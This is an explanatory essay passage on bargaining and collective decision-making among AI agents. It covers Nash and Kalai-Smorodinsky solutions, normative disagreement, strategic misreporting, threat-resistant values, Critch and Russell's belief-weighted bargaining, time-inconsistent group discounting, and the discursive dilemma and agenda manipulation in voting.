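A weight of 0.7 has no meaning until someone chooses the units. If A's column ran from 0 to 100 instead, the Nash agreement would stay the same, but A's weight would fall to about 0.19.

Nash's own example shows how the outcome can be independent of the units used to measure each person's gains. Bill and Jack have nine objects to swap and no money. In the swap with the highest product of their gains, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. Nash called the scales arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. Maximizing the sum of the raw points would lead to a different swap, in which Bill keeps a ball that is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. The two scales had no exchange rate to begin with, but the bargain sets one, the 12 to 5 ratio of the gains. If one of Jack's points therefore counts for 2.4 of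 Bill's, giving each object to whoever values it more produces exactly Nash's swap.

Some rules require a common scale for the agents' utilities. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists two of them, the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, and the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smaller of the two gains. Multiplying A's column by 3 makes the sum favour the fast release over the staged one, 30 to 28, though A's preferences haven't changed.

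A common fix is to normalise, for instance by scoring each agent's best option 10 and its worst 0, as the running example does. This assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to every agent, which observing their choices can't confirm. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. If we add a release worth −20 to A and 0 to B, then rescale, A's scores for fast, staged and slow become 10, 9 and 6.67, while B's stay at 0, 7 and 10. The slow release now has the highest total, because adding an option that is very bad for A shrank the differences between A's other scores.

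Money can supply a common scale if both agents value each extra dollar equally. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes two people splitting tokens that they can cash in at different rates. Say there are 100 tokens, worth $1 each to Alice and 10 cents each to Bob. Without payments between them, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 tokens each, for a total of $55. If Alice takes all the tokens and can commit to paying Bob, they have $100 to share. With such payments allowed, the Nash solution gives each of them $50.

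### Disagreeing about what is fair

When A can get 5 alone, A does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B does better under Nash's. The two solutions differ by about 0.49 points for A and 1.14 for B. If each insists on its preferred solution and the talks fail, A loses at least 2.5 points and B at least 4.7. Each can defend its preference with respectable axioms. The economist Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it.

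Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and study what happens when companies train their agents separately. Their simplest case is a game in which two players get nothing unless they pick the same action. If both pick the first action, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1; if both pick the second, each gets 2. The first action is best under the utilitarian rule and the second under the egalitarian rule, while a fair coin toss between them maximises the Nash product.

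Researchers trained agents with two kinds of learning algorithm on four games, then paired agents that had not trained together. In the two games with a single cooperative outcome, the pairs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairs did slightly worse when both agents followed the same standard of fairness and much worse when they followed different ones. Sometimes an agent classified its partner's play as cheating and punished it, although the partner was only following another impartial standard. The agents were small programs that fully knew each other's rewards, and they were very different from language models. The result still matters because the agents failed even though they were not selfish and hid nothing from each other.

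One remedy is to make agents flexible. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards, and an agent that noticed its partner following a different standard drew again from its list instead of punishing. Pairs then failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either of two standards will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Being stubborn is also risky, since two stubborn agents get nothing if they insist on different standards.

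Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested a middle course. Suppose Alice offers Bob $40 out of $100, and Bob thinks $50 is fair. Bob accepts with a probability just below 5/6. Alice can then expect slightly less than the $50 she would keep by making the offer Bob considers fair, so the lower offer doesn't benefit her, but they still usually make a deal. Bob can expect about $33, which is $17 less than he considers fair.

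Economists have also looked for a neutral way to choose between the solutions. Nalebuff notes that van Damme (1986) devised a procedure for resolving competing solutions that leads to Nash's. Two agents would still have to agree to use it. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asked which norms a society could most easily sustain when people can break them at a cost. Depending on assumptions about technology, the answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money, or something else.

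A more modest aim is to make disagreement less damaging. Macé (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarises a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that when agents are transparent enough to one another, each has an incentive to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. That would help even if the agents never agreed on what is fair. The simplest solution is for developers to settle on one standard before deployment, but no theorem shows that they have a reason to pick the same one.

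### Misreporting preferences

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Without that knowledge, an agent can gain by lying about its own preferences. Suppose the outside options are 0, the agents apply the Nash solution to whatever numbers they report, and A claims that the staged release is worth only 4 to it. The solution then adds a one-sixth chance of the fast release to compensate A. Under their true preferences, A gets 7.5 and B gets 5.83, the same as if A had been truthful and had an outside option of 5.

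| True worth to A, B | B is honest | B claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 7, 7 | 5.83, 7.5 |
| A claims 4 | 7.5, 5.83 | 5, 5 |

If both claim 4, the staged release looks worse than a coin toss between fast and slow, so they toss the coin and get 5 each. Each agent does best if it alone lies, but should be honest if it expects the other to lie.

Rules that reward honesty cannot guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item and cannot be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone can force the parties to take part. Some good deals will fail because one side held out for a better price. An MIT OpenCourseWare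 (2024) lecture on bargaining names incomplete information as a leading explanation for delays and failed agreements, including strikes, lawsuits and wars.

The theorem depends on the valuations being private, and some forum writers expect advanced AI systems to get around this by verifying one another's claims. If one agent claims a hidden advantage, the two could agree on a test, and the other could commit beforehand to concede more if the test confirms the claim. Critics reply that merely announcing a secret advantage gives part of it away, and that a capable agent might fake the evidence. It is also unclear what an inspector would look for in a current language model, since in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment the preferences fitted to a model's choices did not predict how hard it worked.

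### Threats

In Nash's 1950 model, neither side can hurt the other without the other's consent, so threats play no role. Where agents can do such harm, an agent can also gain weight by making disagreement worse for its partner. Suppose that if the talks fail, A can corrupt B's test systems, so that B would lose 14 points and A would gain nothing. B's outside option is now −14. The threat moves the Nash solution from 7 each to 8 for A and 4.67 for B, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 7.89 and 4.93, without A having to carry it out.

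Some bargaining solutions take threats into account. One is the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which Adam and Ehud Kalai proposed for agents that can pay each other. It starts from a hypothetical fight in which, as *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains, each agent maximises its own utility minus the other's. The agents then split whatever they gain by cooperating instead.

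A later post in the same forum series proposes the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction") as an alternative that rewards threats less. In the simplest case, one agent acts and the other can only pay. Applied to the running example, the points are dollars and B chooses the release. B could also sabotage A, which would cost A $20 and leave B with nothing.

| Payoffs to A, B | B cannot sabotage | B can sabotage |
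|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | $2, $12 | −$3, $17 |
| ROSE value | $4, $10 | $4, $10 |

Under the ROSE value, A offers B just enough to match the best B could do for itself. B can get $10 from the slow release, so A pays it $3 (strictly, $3.01) to choose the staged release. The sabotage option makes no difference, because B wouldn't want to use it for its own sake.

The argument for this split starts with a simpler game. B has the fast release, the staged release and an invented option worth $4 to A and $10 to B. No option is worth more than $14 in total. A is sure of at least $4 if it pays nothing, and B can secure $10, so they must get exactly those amounts. Next, B gains devices that can destroy any amount of either agent's payoff at no cost. By definition, these don't change a threat-resistant solution. B can now imitate both the slow release and the sabotage by choosing the invented option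 and destroying part of the payoffs, so adding the real versions changes nothing. Finally, B loses the devices and the invented option. Having fewer options can't help B, but B can still secure $10 with the slow release, so the split stays at $4 and $10.

One reader objected that this treats honest traders badly. If a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, Alice owes him only a cent. The reader suggested that the baker phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he can still keep the dollar at that point, so Alice has to offer $1.01.

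When both agents can act, the ROSE value averages over which of them makes the first offer, and the proof that it is the only acceptable split no longer fully applies. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, so the agents would still have to bargain over which to use. ROSE also protects only against threats that destroy utility without helping or hurting the agent that carries them out. If B enjoyed the sabotage and valued it at $11, the best it could do for itself would rise to $11, and A would have to pay $4 instead of $3. Developers who expected other agents to bargain this way would have a reason to train theirs to enjoy carrying out threats.

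## What happens when the agents disagree about facts or differ in patience?

So far A and B have differed only in what they want, but they might also disagree about the facts, such as how likely a fast release is to crash. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. When the agents' probabilities differ, the deal that both like best often includes a bet, and the weights in their joint goal then shift towards whoever predicted better. A difference in patience also shifts the weights, even if neither agent is wrong about the facts.

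### A bet on a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how two parties with different beliefs should program a machine that will act for both. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 points from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

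If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is in effect a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this plan, and Bob also expects 27, so both prefer it to an even split.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this plan. If Alice's weight is w, giving her the whole cake scores 30w, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − w). Whatever the colour, Alice gets everything if w is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if w is below 1/3, and they share if w is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch and Russell show that one of the owners would still expect no more than 20.

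### How the weights shift

Their general result covers a machine that makes a series of decisions, with a new observation before each one. A plan is Pareto-optimal, with each party judging it by its own beliefs, exactly when there are starting weights for which the machine always picks the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(o | a) × E_A + w_B × P_B(o | a) × E_B

- w_A and w_B are the starting weights, which add up to 1. The parties settle them before the machine starts.
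- P_A(o | a) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it has taken. P_B(o | a) is the same for Bob.
- E_A is Alice's expected utility if the machine takes the action now and follows the plan afterwards. It uses Alice's beliefs, updated on the observations. E_B uses Bob's.

The formula is recursive because the value of acting now depends on what the machine will do later. We apply it by solving the last decision first and working backwards.

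Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their utilities are now multiplied by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which shifts the weights from 50:50 to 90:10. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. A green cake would have shifted the weights to 10:90. The starting weights matter little here, since the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green for any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82.

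Critch and Russell reuse the earlier argument about convex shapes, with each party valuing whole plans by its own beliefs, to show that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of those values. They then treat the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts, and likewise for Bob. The best plan for this imaginary world also maximises the weighted sum. Each observation is evidence of how the coin landed, so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies each side's odds by the probability that side gave to the observation.

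An earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), calls the coin a fiction. Alice gets the cake because she and Bob both wanted the bet, and her success in predicting the colour is no evidence that her appetite matters more than his. If they had held the same beliefs, P_A and P_B would always be equal, the weights would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

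Mild disagreements can also have an effect if they add up. Suppose A and B leave the choice of release to a machine that first runs three independent tests. The results don't change what any release is worth to either agent, but A thinks each test has a 60% chance of passing and B thinks 40%. Starting from equal weights, each pass multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5. Three passes raise A's weight to 0.77, above the 0.7 at which the fast release overtakes the staged one. The machine chooses the fast release after three passes, the slow one after three failures, and the staged one otherwise. Each agent expects 7.2 points from this plan, a little more than the 7 from a guaranteed staged release, but accepts a small chance of getting nothing.

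Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that works this way and studied its behaviour in a simple environment (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*). Its weights, like those in the theorem, come from a rule that its designers wrote in. Two agents bargaining without such a machine would have to keep to the shifting weights themselves.

Keeping to the deal is hard for whoever loses. When the red cake arrives, Bob gets nothing. He and Alice now agree about the colour, so they have nothing left to bet on, and he would like to reopen the deal and split the cake. If both expect from the start that the loser will reopen the deal and that they will then share equally, the plan is worth 20 to each of them instead of 27. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts with explicit bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties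 remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They left for future work the case in which the parties keep some control over the machine, where the problem of enforcement is most serious.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but no single probability would justify both their preferences. If the chance of a red cake is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. It beats the even split for Alice only if p is above 2/3, and for Bob only if p is below 1/3. If p is 1/2, the bet is worth only 15 to each.

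*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. One group of citizens expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and habits, which they welcome because they think the old way of life is backward. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience, because their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation has offered to build it as soon as they agree. Mongin argues that the organisation should give their agreement no weight. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a grimmer example, in which two sides agree to go to war when both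 are confident.

He argues that an outsider who judges what is good for the group needs reasons, and that a preference is not itself a reason. The outsider therefore has to look at why people prefer the bridge. If their reasons contradict each other, the outsider can't accept all of them and needs some further principle to choose between them. The bridge may still be a good idea, but unanimity alone can't show that it is.

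Whether spurious agreement should count depends on whether we are predicting what the agents will do or judging the result. Two agents that bargain don't need an outsider's approval, so Alice and Bob will sign the contract even though their agreement is spurious. A developer or regulator deciding whether the contract is good is in the outsider's position, so Mongin's argument applies. If we treat one of Alice's points as equal to one of Bob's, the bet always produces 30 points in total and the even split always produces 40. An overseer who knows only that Alice and Bob can't both be right can still see that the bet lowers the total.

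One response is to respect the members' agreement about outcomes but not about plans. This is roughly the position of what economists call the ex post school. The joint utility function then combines the members' utilities, and the group forms its own probabilities in some other way. With equal weights, a robot following this approach would halve the cake whatever probability it gave to red. Alice and Bob would both expect to be 7 points worse off as a result, so they would have a reason to replace it. Mongin also complains that the school doesn't say how the group should form its probabilities.

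Mongin extends his argument to cases where everyone agrees about the facts. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want only the destruction and the sentimentalists want only the comfort, but both groups support the bridge because each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin considers this unanimity spurious too. That seems to go too far, at least for bargaining. A likes the staged release because some users get the new version tonight, B likes it because the rest must wait for testing, and each sees the other's reason as a cost. By Mongin's standard, their shared preference for a staged release over no release would be spurious, and so would most compromises. The argument is stronger when the agents disagree about facts, because then at least one of them has made a mistake.

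### Would the agents share evidence until they agreed?

If capable agents compared their evidence before making a deal, they might have no disagreement left to bet on. Mongin shows how much exchanging opinions can change. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%.

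If both answer 10%, the average is also 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls and that the total is certainly even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they will realise this too, and both will switch to 100%. Mongin uses this example of mistaken agreement to argue against repairing the unanimity premise by respecting agreement only when people share the reasons behind it.

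Critch and Russell assume that this exchange has already happened, and that each party knows the other's beliefs and has no wish to revise its own. This is a demanding assumption. As Mongin recounts, Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. So if Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners and still disagree, they must have had different probabilities before seeing any evidence.

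Suppose instead that both agents started at 50%, and each then saw a separate clue of equal strength, one pointing to red and the other to green. The clues cancel out when combined, so both agents return to 50%. The bet is now worth 15 to each, so they split the cake, and their weights never change.

The agents might not want to share what they know. If Bob alone has seen that the cake is green, he gets 30 by keeping quiet and betting, and only 20 if he tells Alice and they split it. However, his eagerness to bet is evidence that he knows something, and a capable Alice would ask what. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for Bob's information, but leaves open how to design such a trade.

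Agents can also gain by lying about their beliefs. If the starting weights stay at 50:50 and Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely, a red cake moves the weights only to 64:36. Alice's weight is then below the 2/3 she needs to get the whole cake, so the robot halves it. A green cake still goes to Bob. He expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 by his true beliefs, up from 27. Alice expects 18, less than she would get from an even split. She would have reason to demand a higher starting weight or to doubt what Bob says. Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs among the problems his result doesn't solve.

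Whether differently trained agents can resolve a disagreement about facts depends largely on its cause. If one developer's training data included more crash reports, its agent has evidence that the other lacks, and the two could in principle come to agree. The agent may be unable to share the reports and have only its conclusion to offer, but the urn example shows that conclusions can carry a lot of information. If training gave the agents different starting assumptions about how to read the same reports, they could share all their evidence and still disagree. This second case is the only one in which capable, honest agents would still have a reason to bet.

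### Agents that differ in patience

An agent's yearly discount factor is how much it values a point next year relative to a point this year. Suppose A's factor is 0.5 and B's is 0.9. Neither agent will change its mind about a plan just because time has passed, since each applies the same factor to every year of delay.

The pair can change its mind about a plan as time passes. With equal weights, A and B together value a point next year at (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 of a point now. They value a point in two years at (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53 of a point now, which is about 0.76 of a point next year. The pair is therefore less patient about a one-year delay that starts now than about one that starts next year, although each agent alone is equally patient about both.

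Suppose they share a computing budget. Each gets 10 points if they spend it next year, or 14 if they wait until the year after. Today, spending next year is worth 10 × 0.70 = 7 and waiting is worth 14 × 0.53 ≈ 7.4, so they plan to wait. If they apply equal weights again when next year arrives, spending is worth 10 and waiting is worth 14 × 0.70 = 9.8, so they spend. The pair reversed its plan even though A always preferred to spend and B always preferred to wait.

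Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem isn't specific to averages. They considered groups whose members have different discount factors and choose a common stream of benefits. Any reasonably smooth way of combining the members' utilities that respects unanimity must either follow a single member or be time-inconsistent, meaning that the group's choices depend on when the options arise. It may seem that the group could simply adopt a discount factor between its members'. These three plans, adapted from Jackson and Yariv's example, show why that fails:

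| Points in years 1, 2 and 3 | Worth at factor 0 | Worth at factor 0.5 | Worth at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

If two members have discount factors of 0 and 1, both prefer rewards of (11, 4, 16) over three periods to (10, 10, 10). A group that used a factor of 0.5 would choose (10, 10, 10) and overrule them both. Voting doesn't help either, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third member has a factor of 0.5, majorities prefer (11, 4, 16) to (10, 10, 10), (12, 4, 13) to (11, 4, 16), and (10, 10, 10) to (12, 4, 13).

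Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose for recipients whose discount factors differed. The payoffs were tokens in three colours, one for each of three dates, and each colour's value varied by recipient. Three quarters of the choosers favoured early rewards more strongly when those rewards were immediate, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that a group can keep to its plans after all. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency implicitly requires the group to rank future plans in the same way whatever the date. Without that requirement, A and B can avoid reversals by changing their weights over time. After t years, A's weight has to be

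w_A × 0.5^t / (w_A × 0.5^t + w_B × 0.9^t)

If they start with equal weights, A's weight falls to 0.36 after one year, 0.24 after two and 0.05 after five. When next year arrives, the pair's discount factor for a further year is 0.76, so waiting is worth about 10.6, and they wait as planned. The weights follow the same rule as in the cake example, with discount factors replacing the probabilities of the observations. But Alice and Bob each expected their own weight to rise, whereas A knows from the start that it will lose almost all of its weight.

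A can still accept these terms, because it cares mostly about the early years, when it has the most weight. The temptation to reopen the deal comes later. Millner and Heal describe twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of hers. A planner who keeps to the original deal leaves the sisters alone, but one who gives them equal weight again at this point has a reason to move some of Bertha's savings to Ada. If Bertha expects this, she has less reason to save.

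Millner and Heal think resetting the weights is often hard to defend within one group of people, but may more realistically describe decisions that pass from one generation to the next. AI agents could resemble the generations more than the twins. If developers replace A with a new version every year, each version arrives after its predecessor has benefited from the early spending, and it may not accept a starting weight of 0.36.

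## Can a group end up with an aim that every member rejects?

When agents bargain, each can refuse a deal. If A and B are about to settle on one release but both prefer another, either can propose the one they prefer and the other will accept. A Pareto-optimal bargain therefore never ends on a result that every member ranks below an available alternative. Bargains can fall short of this standard, as when A and B both lied about the staged release and got 5 points each instead of 7. Many groups instead vote, or split a decision into parts and settle each part separately. Neither method requires every member to accept the final result.

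### A release that no agent would approve

Suppose a third agent, C, joins A and B. The three agree to ship a product only if it is stable, secure and legal, and each believes that a different condition fails:

| | Stable? | Secure? | Legal? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on whether to ship, they refuse by three votes to none. If they vote on each condition and let their rule decide whether to ship, each condition passes by two votes to one and the product ships. A software pipeline could easily work this way, starting a release automatically once every check has a majority. No agent has reasoned badly. A different pair of agents supports each condition, so no agent supports all three.

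In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a worker-owned company with the same pattern of votes. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three are against it, yet majorities think that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found a milder version in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract existed and another that the defendant broke it, although only one judge in three believes both.

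Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and risk reaching a conclusion that most or all of its members reject.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

The problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit considered any procedure that turns the members' yes-or-no judgements into judgements for the group, and set three conditions:

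- The procedure works for every combination of views, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It treats members alike, so it doesn't matter who casts which vote.
- It treats questions alike, so the same pattern of votes gives the same answer on every question.

They proved that no procedure can satisfy all three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views that includes whatever follows from them. The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that has to judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true.

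A group therefore has to give something up. It could let one member decide everything, or it could give some questions priority and deduce the answers to the rest, which is how A, B and C came to ship the product. It could also require a larger majority. If there are k questions, the group's answers will be consistent as long as it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of the members support. Here there are four questions, so an answer needs more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three agents must support it. The group then refuses to ship and takes no view on any of the conditions.

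This threshold works because fewer than a quarter of the members reject any one accepted answer. Even if different members reject each of the four, at least one member accepts them all. That member's views are consistent, so the four answers are consistent too. But many questions get no answer, and List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on broad agreement would usually be unable to get anything done.

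The dilemma also disappears if the members can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the same answers as the member in the middle. A, B and C can't be arranged this way, because whoever is in the middle doubts a condition that the agents on both sides accept.

### Majority votes that go in a circle

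A, B and C disagreed about facts, but voting can also go wrong when agents agree on the facts and want different things. In a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with older results about combining preferences. Suppose the three agents now have four plans for a release, one of which is simply another plan carried out a week late:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
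|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staged | Staged, a week late | Phone users first | Web users first |
| B | Web users first | Staged | Staged, a week late | Phone users first |
| C | Phone users first | Web users first | Staged | Staged, a week late |

The group starts with the staged release. Someone proposes releasing to web users first, and B and C vote for the change. A and C then vote to start with phone users instead. Finally, A and B vote to replace that plan with the late staged release. The group has now delayed the release by a week, although all three agents would rather have kept the original date. Each agent moved up one place in its ranking with each of the two votes it won, but dropped three places with the one it lost.

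The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that where such circles exist, a series of majority votes between two options at a time can end at any option, provided the voters always choose the one they prefer. This contradicted the economist Gordon Tullock's view that the circles would usually stay within a small range of options, which Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* recounts.

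McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to cases where the options vary in more than one respect, the members' utilities are continuous, and no two members' preferences coincide locally. Except in very special cases, someone who controls the order of the votes can then lead the group from almost any option to almost any other, including one that every member thinks is worse than the starting point.

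A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose agents A, B and C must choose the hours of testing and the percentage of users in the first wave. A wants 20 hours and 20%, B wants 30 hours and 20%, and C wants 25 hours and 29%. Each agent prefers whichever proposal is closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph of the two settings.

| Hours, percentage | Distance from A's ideal | From B's | From C's | Who votes for the change |
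|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 23 (start) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| 25, 18 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | A and B |
| 16, 23 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | A and C |
| 34, 33 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 | B and C |

After three votes, every agent is further from its ideal than at the start. Each vote is a small improvement for two agents and a large loss for the third.

Someone has to choose these proposals carefully, and the voting has to stop at the right moment. If anyone then proposed returning to the start, all three agents would agree. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that such votes move a group towards the centre much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle. *Agenda manipulation*, a forum post, adds that the theorems don't apply if the options lie on one line and each member has a single favourite point, with options getting worse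 in either direction. The median member's favourite then wins. Agents that disagree only about speed therefore avoid these circles, but agents trained by different companies may differ in several respects.

### When voters behave like one agent

An outcome that every member dislikes is not by itself a group goal. Under the predictive test that Jørgensen and colleagues formalised, a model that treats the group as one agent must stay accurate when circumstances change. The researchers compare a detailed model of all the members with a simpler one that replaces them with a single agent. They change something, such as what the members want or what their actions lead to, and the simpler model passes if it still gives the same results as the detailed one.

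Agents that share a goal may still not act as a single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents who share a utility function. They get 2 points if both choose option 1, 1 point if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are at option 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there although both would prefer to be at option 1. A single agent would never do that, so the one-agent model fails. The model succeeds if each agent assumes the other will respond in the best way to its choice, because both then choose option 1.

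The actor-critic systems mentioned earlier, in which an actor follows a critic's scores, do pass. Suppose one action leads to a good state 20% of the time and another 70% of the time, and the system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 otherwise. An accurate critic scores the actions 0.26 and 0.66, so the actor picks the second. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34 and the actor switches to the first, just as a single reward-seeking agent would.

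A standard method for finding incentives in single agents implied that neither part had any reason to influence the state, yet the whole system clearly seemed to have one. Jørgensen and colleagues resolved this puzzle by proving that the one-agent model is valid here. An inspector who checked each part separately could therefore miss the whole system's aim. But neither part opposes the reward, so the members lack this aim rather than reject it.

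Another of their propositions rules out agency at the level of the group when two conditions both hold. The one-agent model must keep all the information that the members' decisions depend on, and each member must follow a fixed rule for turning that information into actions, whatever else changes in the system. For example, one script might release software every Friday and another might withdraw it after 100 crashes. If crashes become ten times as costly, neither script changes its behaviour, so the pair doesn't either. An agent in this theory has to adapt, so the pair isn't an agent, except in the trivial sense in which anything is. The proposition doesn't cover agents that change their rules as they learn, and the paper presents it as only a first step towards a theory of when collective agency will emerge.

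The same paper measures how closely voters act like a single agent under three voting rules. The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point but are harmed by the world total. The researchers then reduced citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to predict the new pollution levels on the assumption that each country is one agent, and compared it with a baseline that always predicted no change.

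| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Error if nothing changes | Error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Median | 89% | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| Random dictator | −9% | 4.65 | 5.08 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best choice, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right for such a country, and the remaining error comes from imperfect training of the network. Median voting does not guarantee the highest total utility, so the model's score under that rule is more informative. When a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, the one-agent model does worse than assuming that nothing changed.

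We can learn little from these results about the voting failures above. Each country chooses a single number, and each citizen has one favourite level once the other countries' levels are fixed. Under these conditions, majority voting doesn't go in circles. The citizens are also formulas, and although Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their test to groups of language models, they don't report having done so.

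### A lasting goal or a mistake?

The late release is a mistake by the predictive test, because an agent that wanted it would keep it when offered the original date, and A, B and C would all abandon it. Their majority votes also form a cycle, so no ranking of the four plans predicts what they will choose. If someone repeatedly arranged the votes to cause delays, the group's behaviour would become predictable, but the aim would belong to whoever arranged the votes.

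The decision to ship could also constrain the group's later decisions. Pettit argues that any group with a purpose builds up a record of judgements and will face new questions whose answers depend on that record. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may also want to spend more on everything else, even if every member has consistent views. The party can't adopt all three policies without being ridiculed, so it will often have to let its earlier decisions settle the new one.

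In the same way, once A, B and C have recorded that the product is fit to ship, they may advertise it and retire the old version. The group would then behave as if it held a belief that every member denies. Pettit calls groups that keep their judgements consistent over time "integrated" and argues that they have beliefs and intentions of their own.

Here, though, the agents reject only a belief. All three still aim to ship only products that are stable, secure and legal. To end up with an *aim* that they all reject, they would have to vote on what to pursue. Pettit thinks his argument extends to this case. If the worker-owned company lets the votes on the danger, the guard and the loss of pay decide, it will form an intention to buy the guard and act on it, against the wishes of every owner. That seems right, but the intention lasts only while the owners keep following the procedure that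 produced it.

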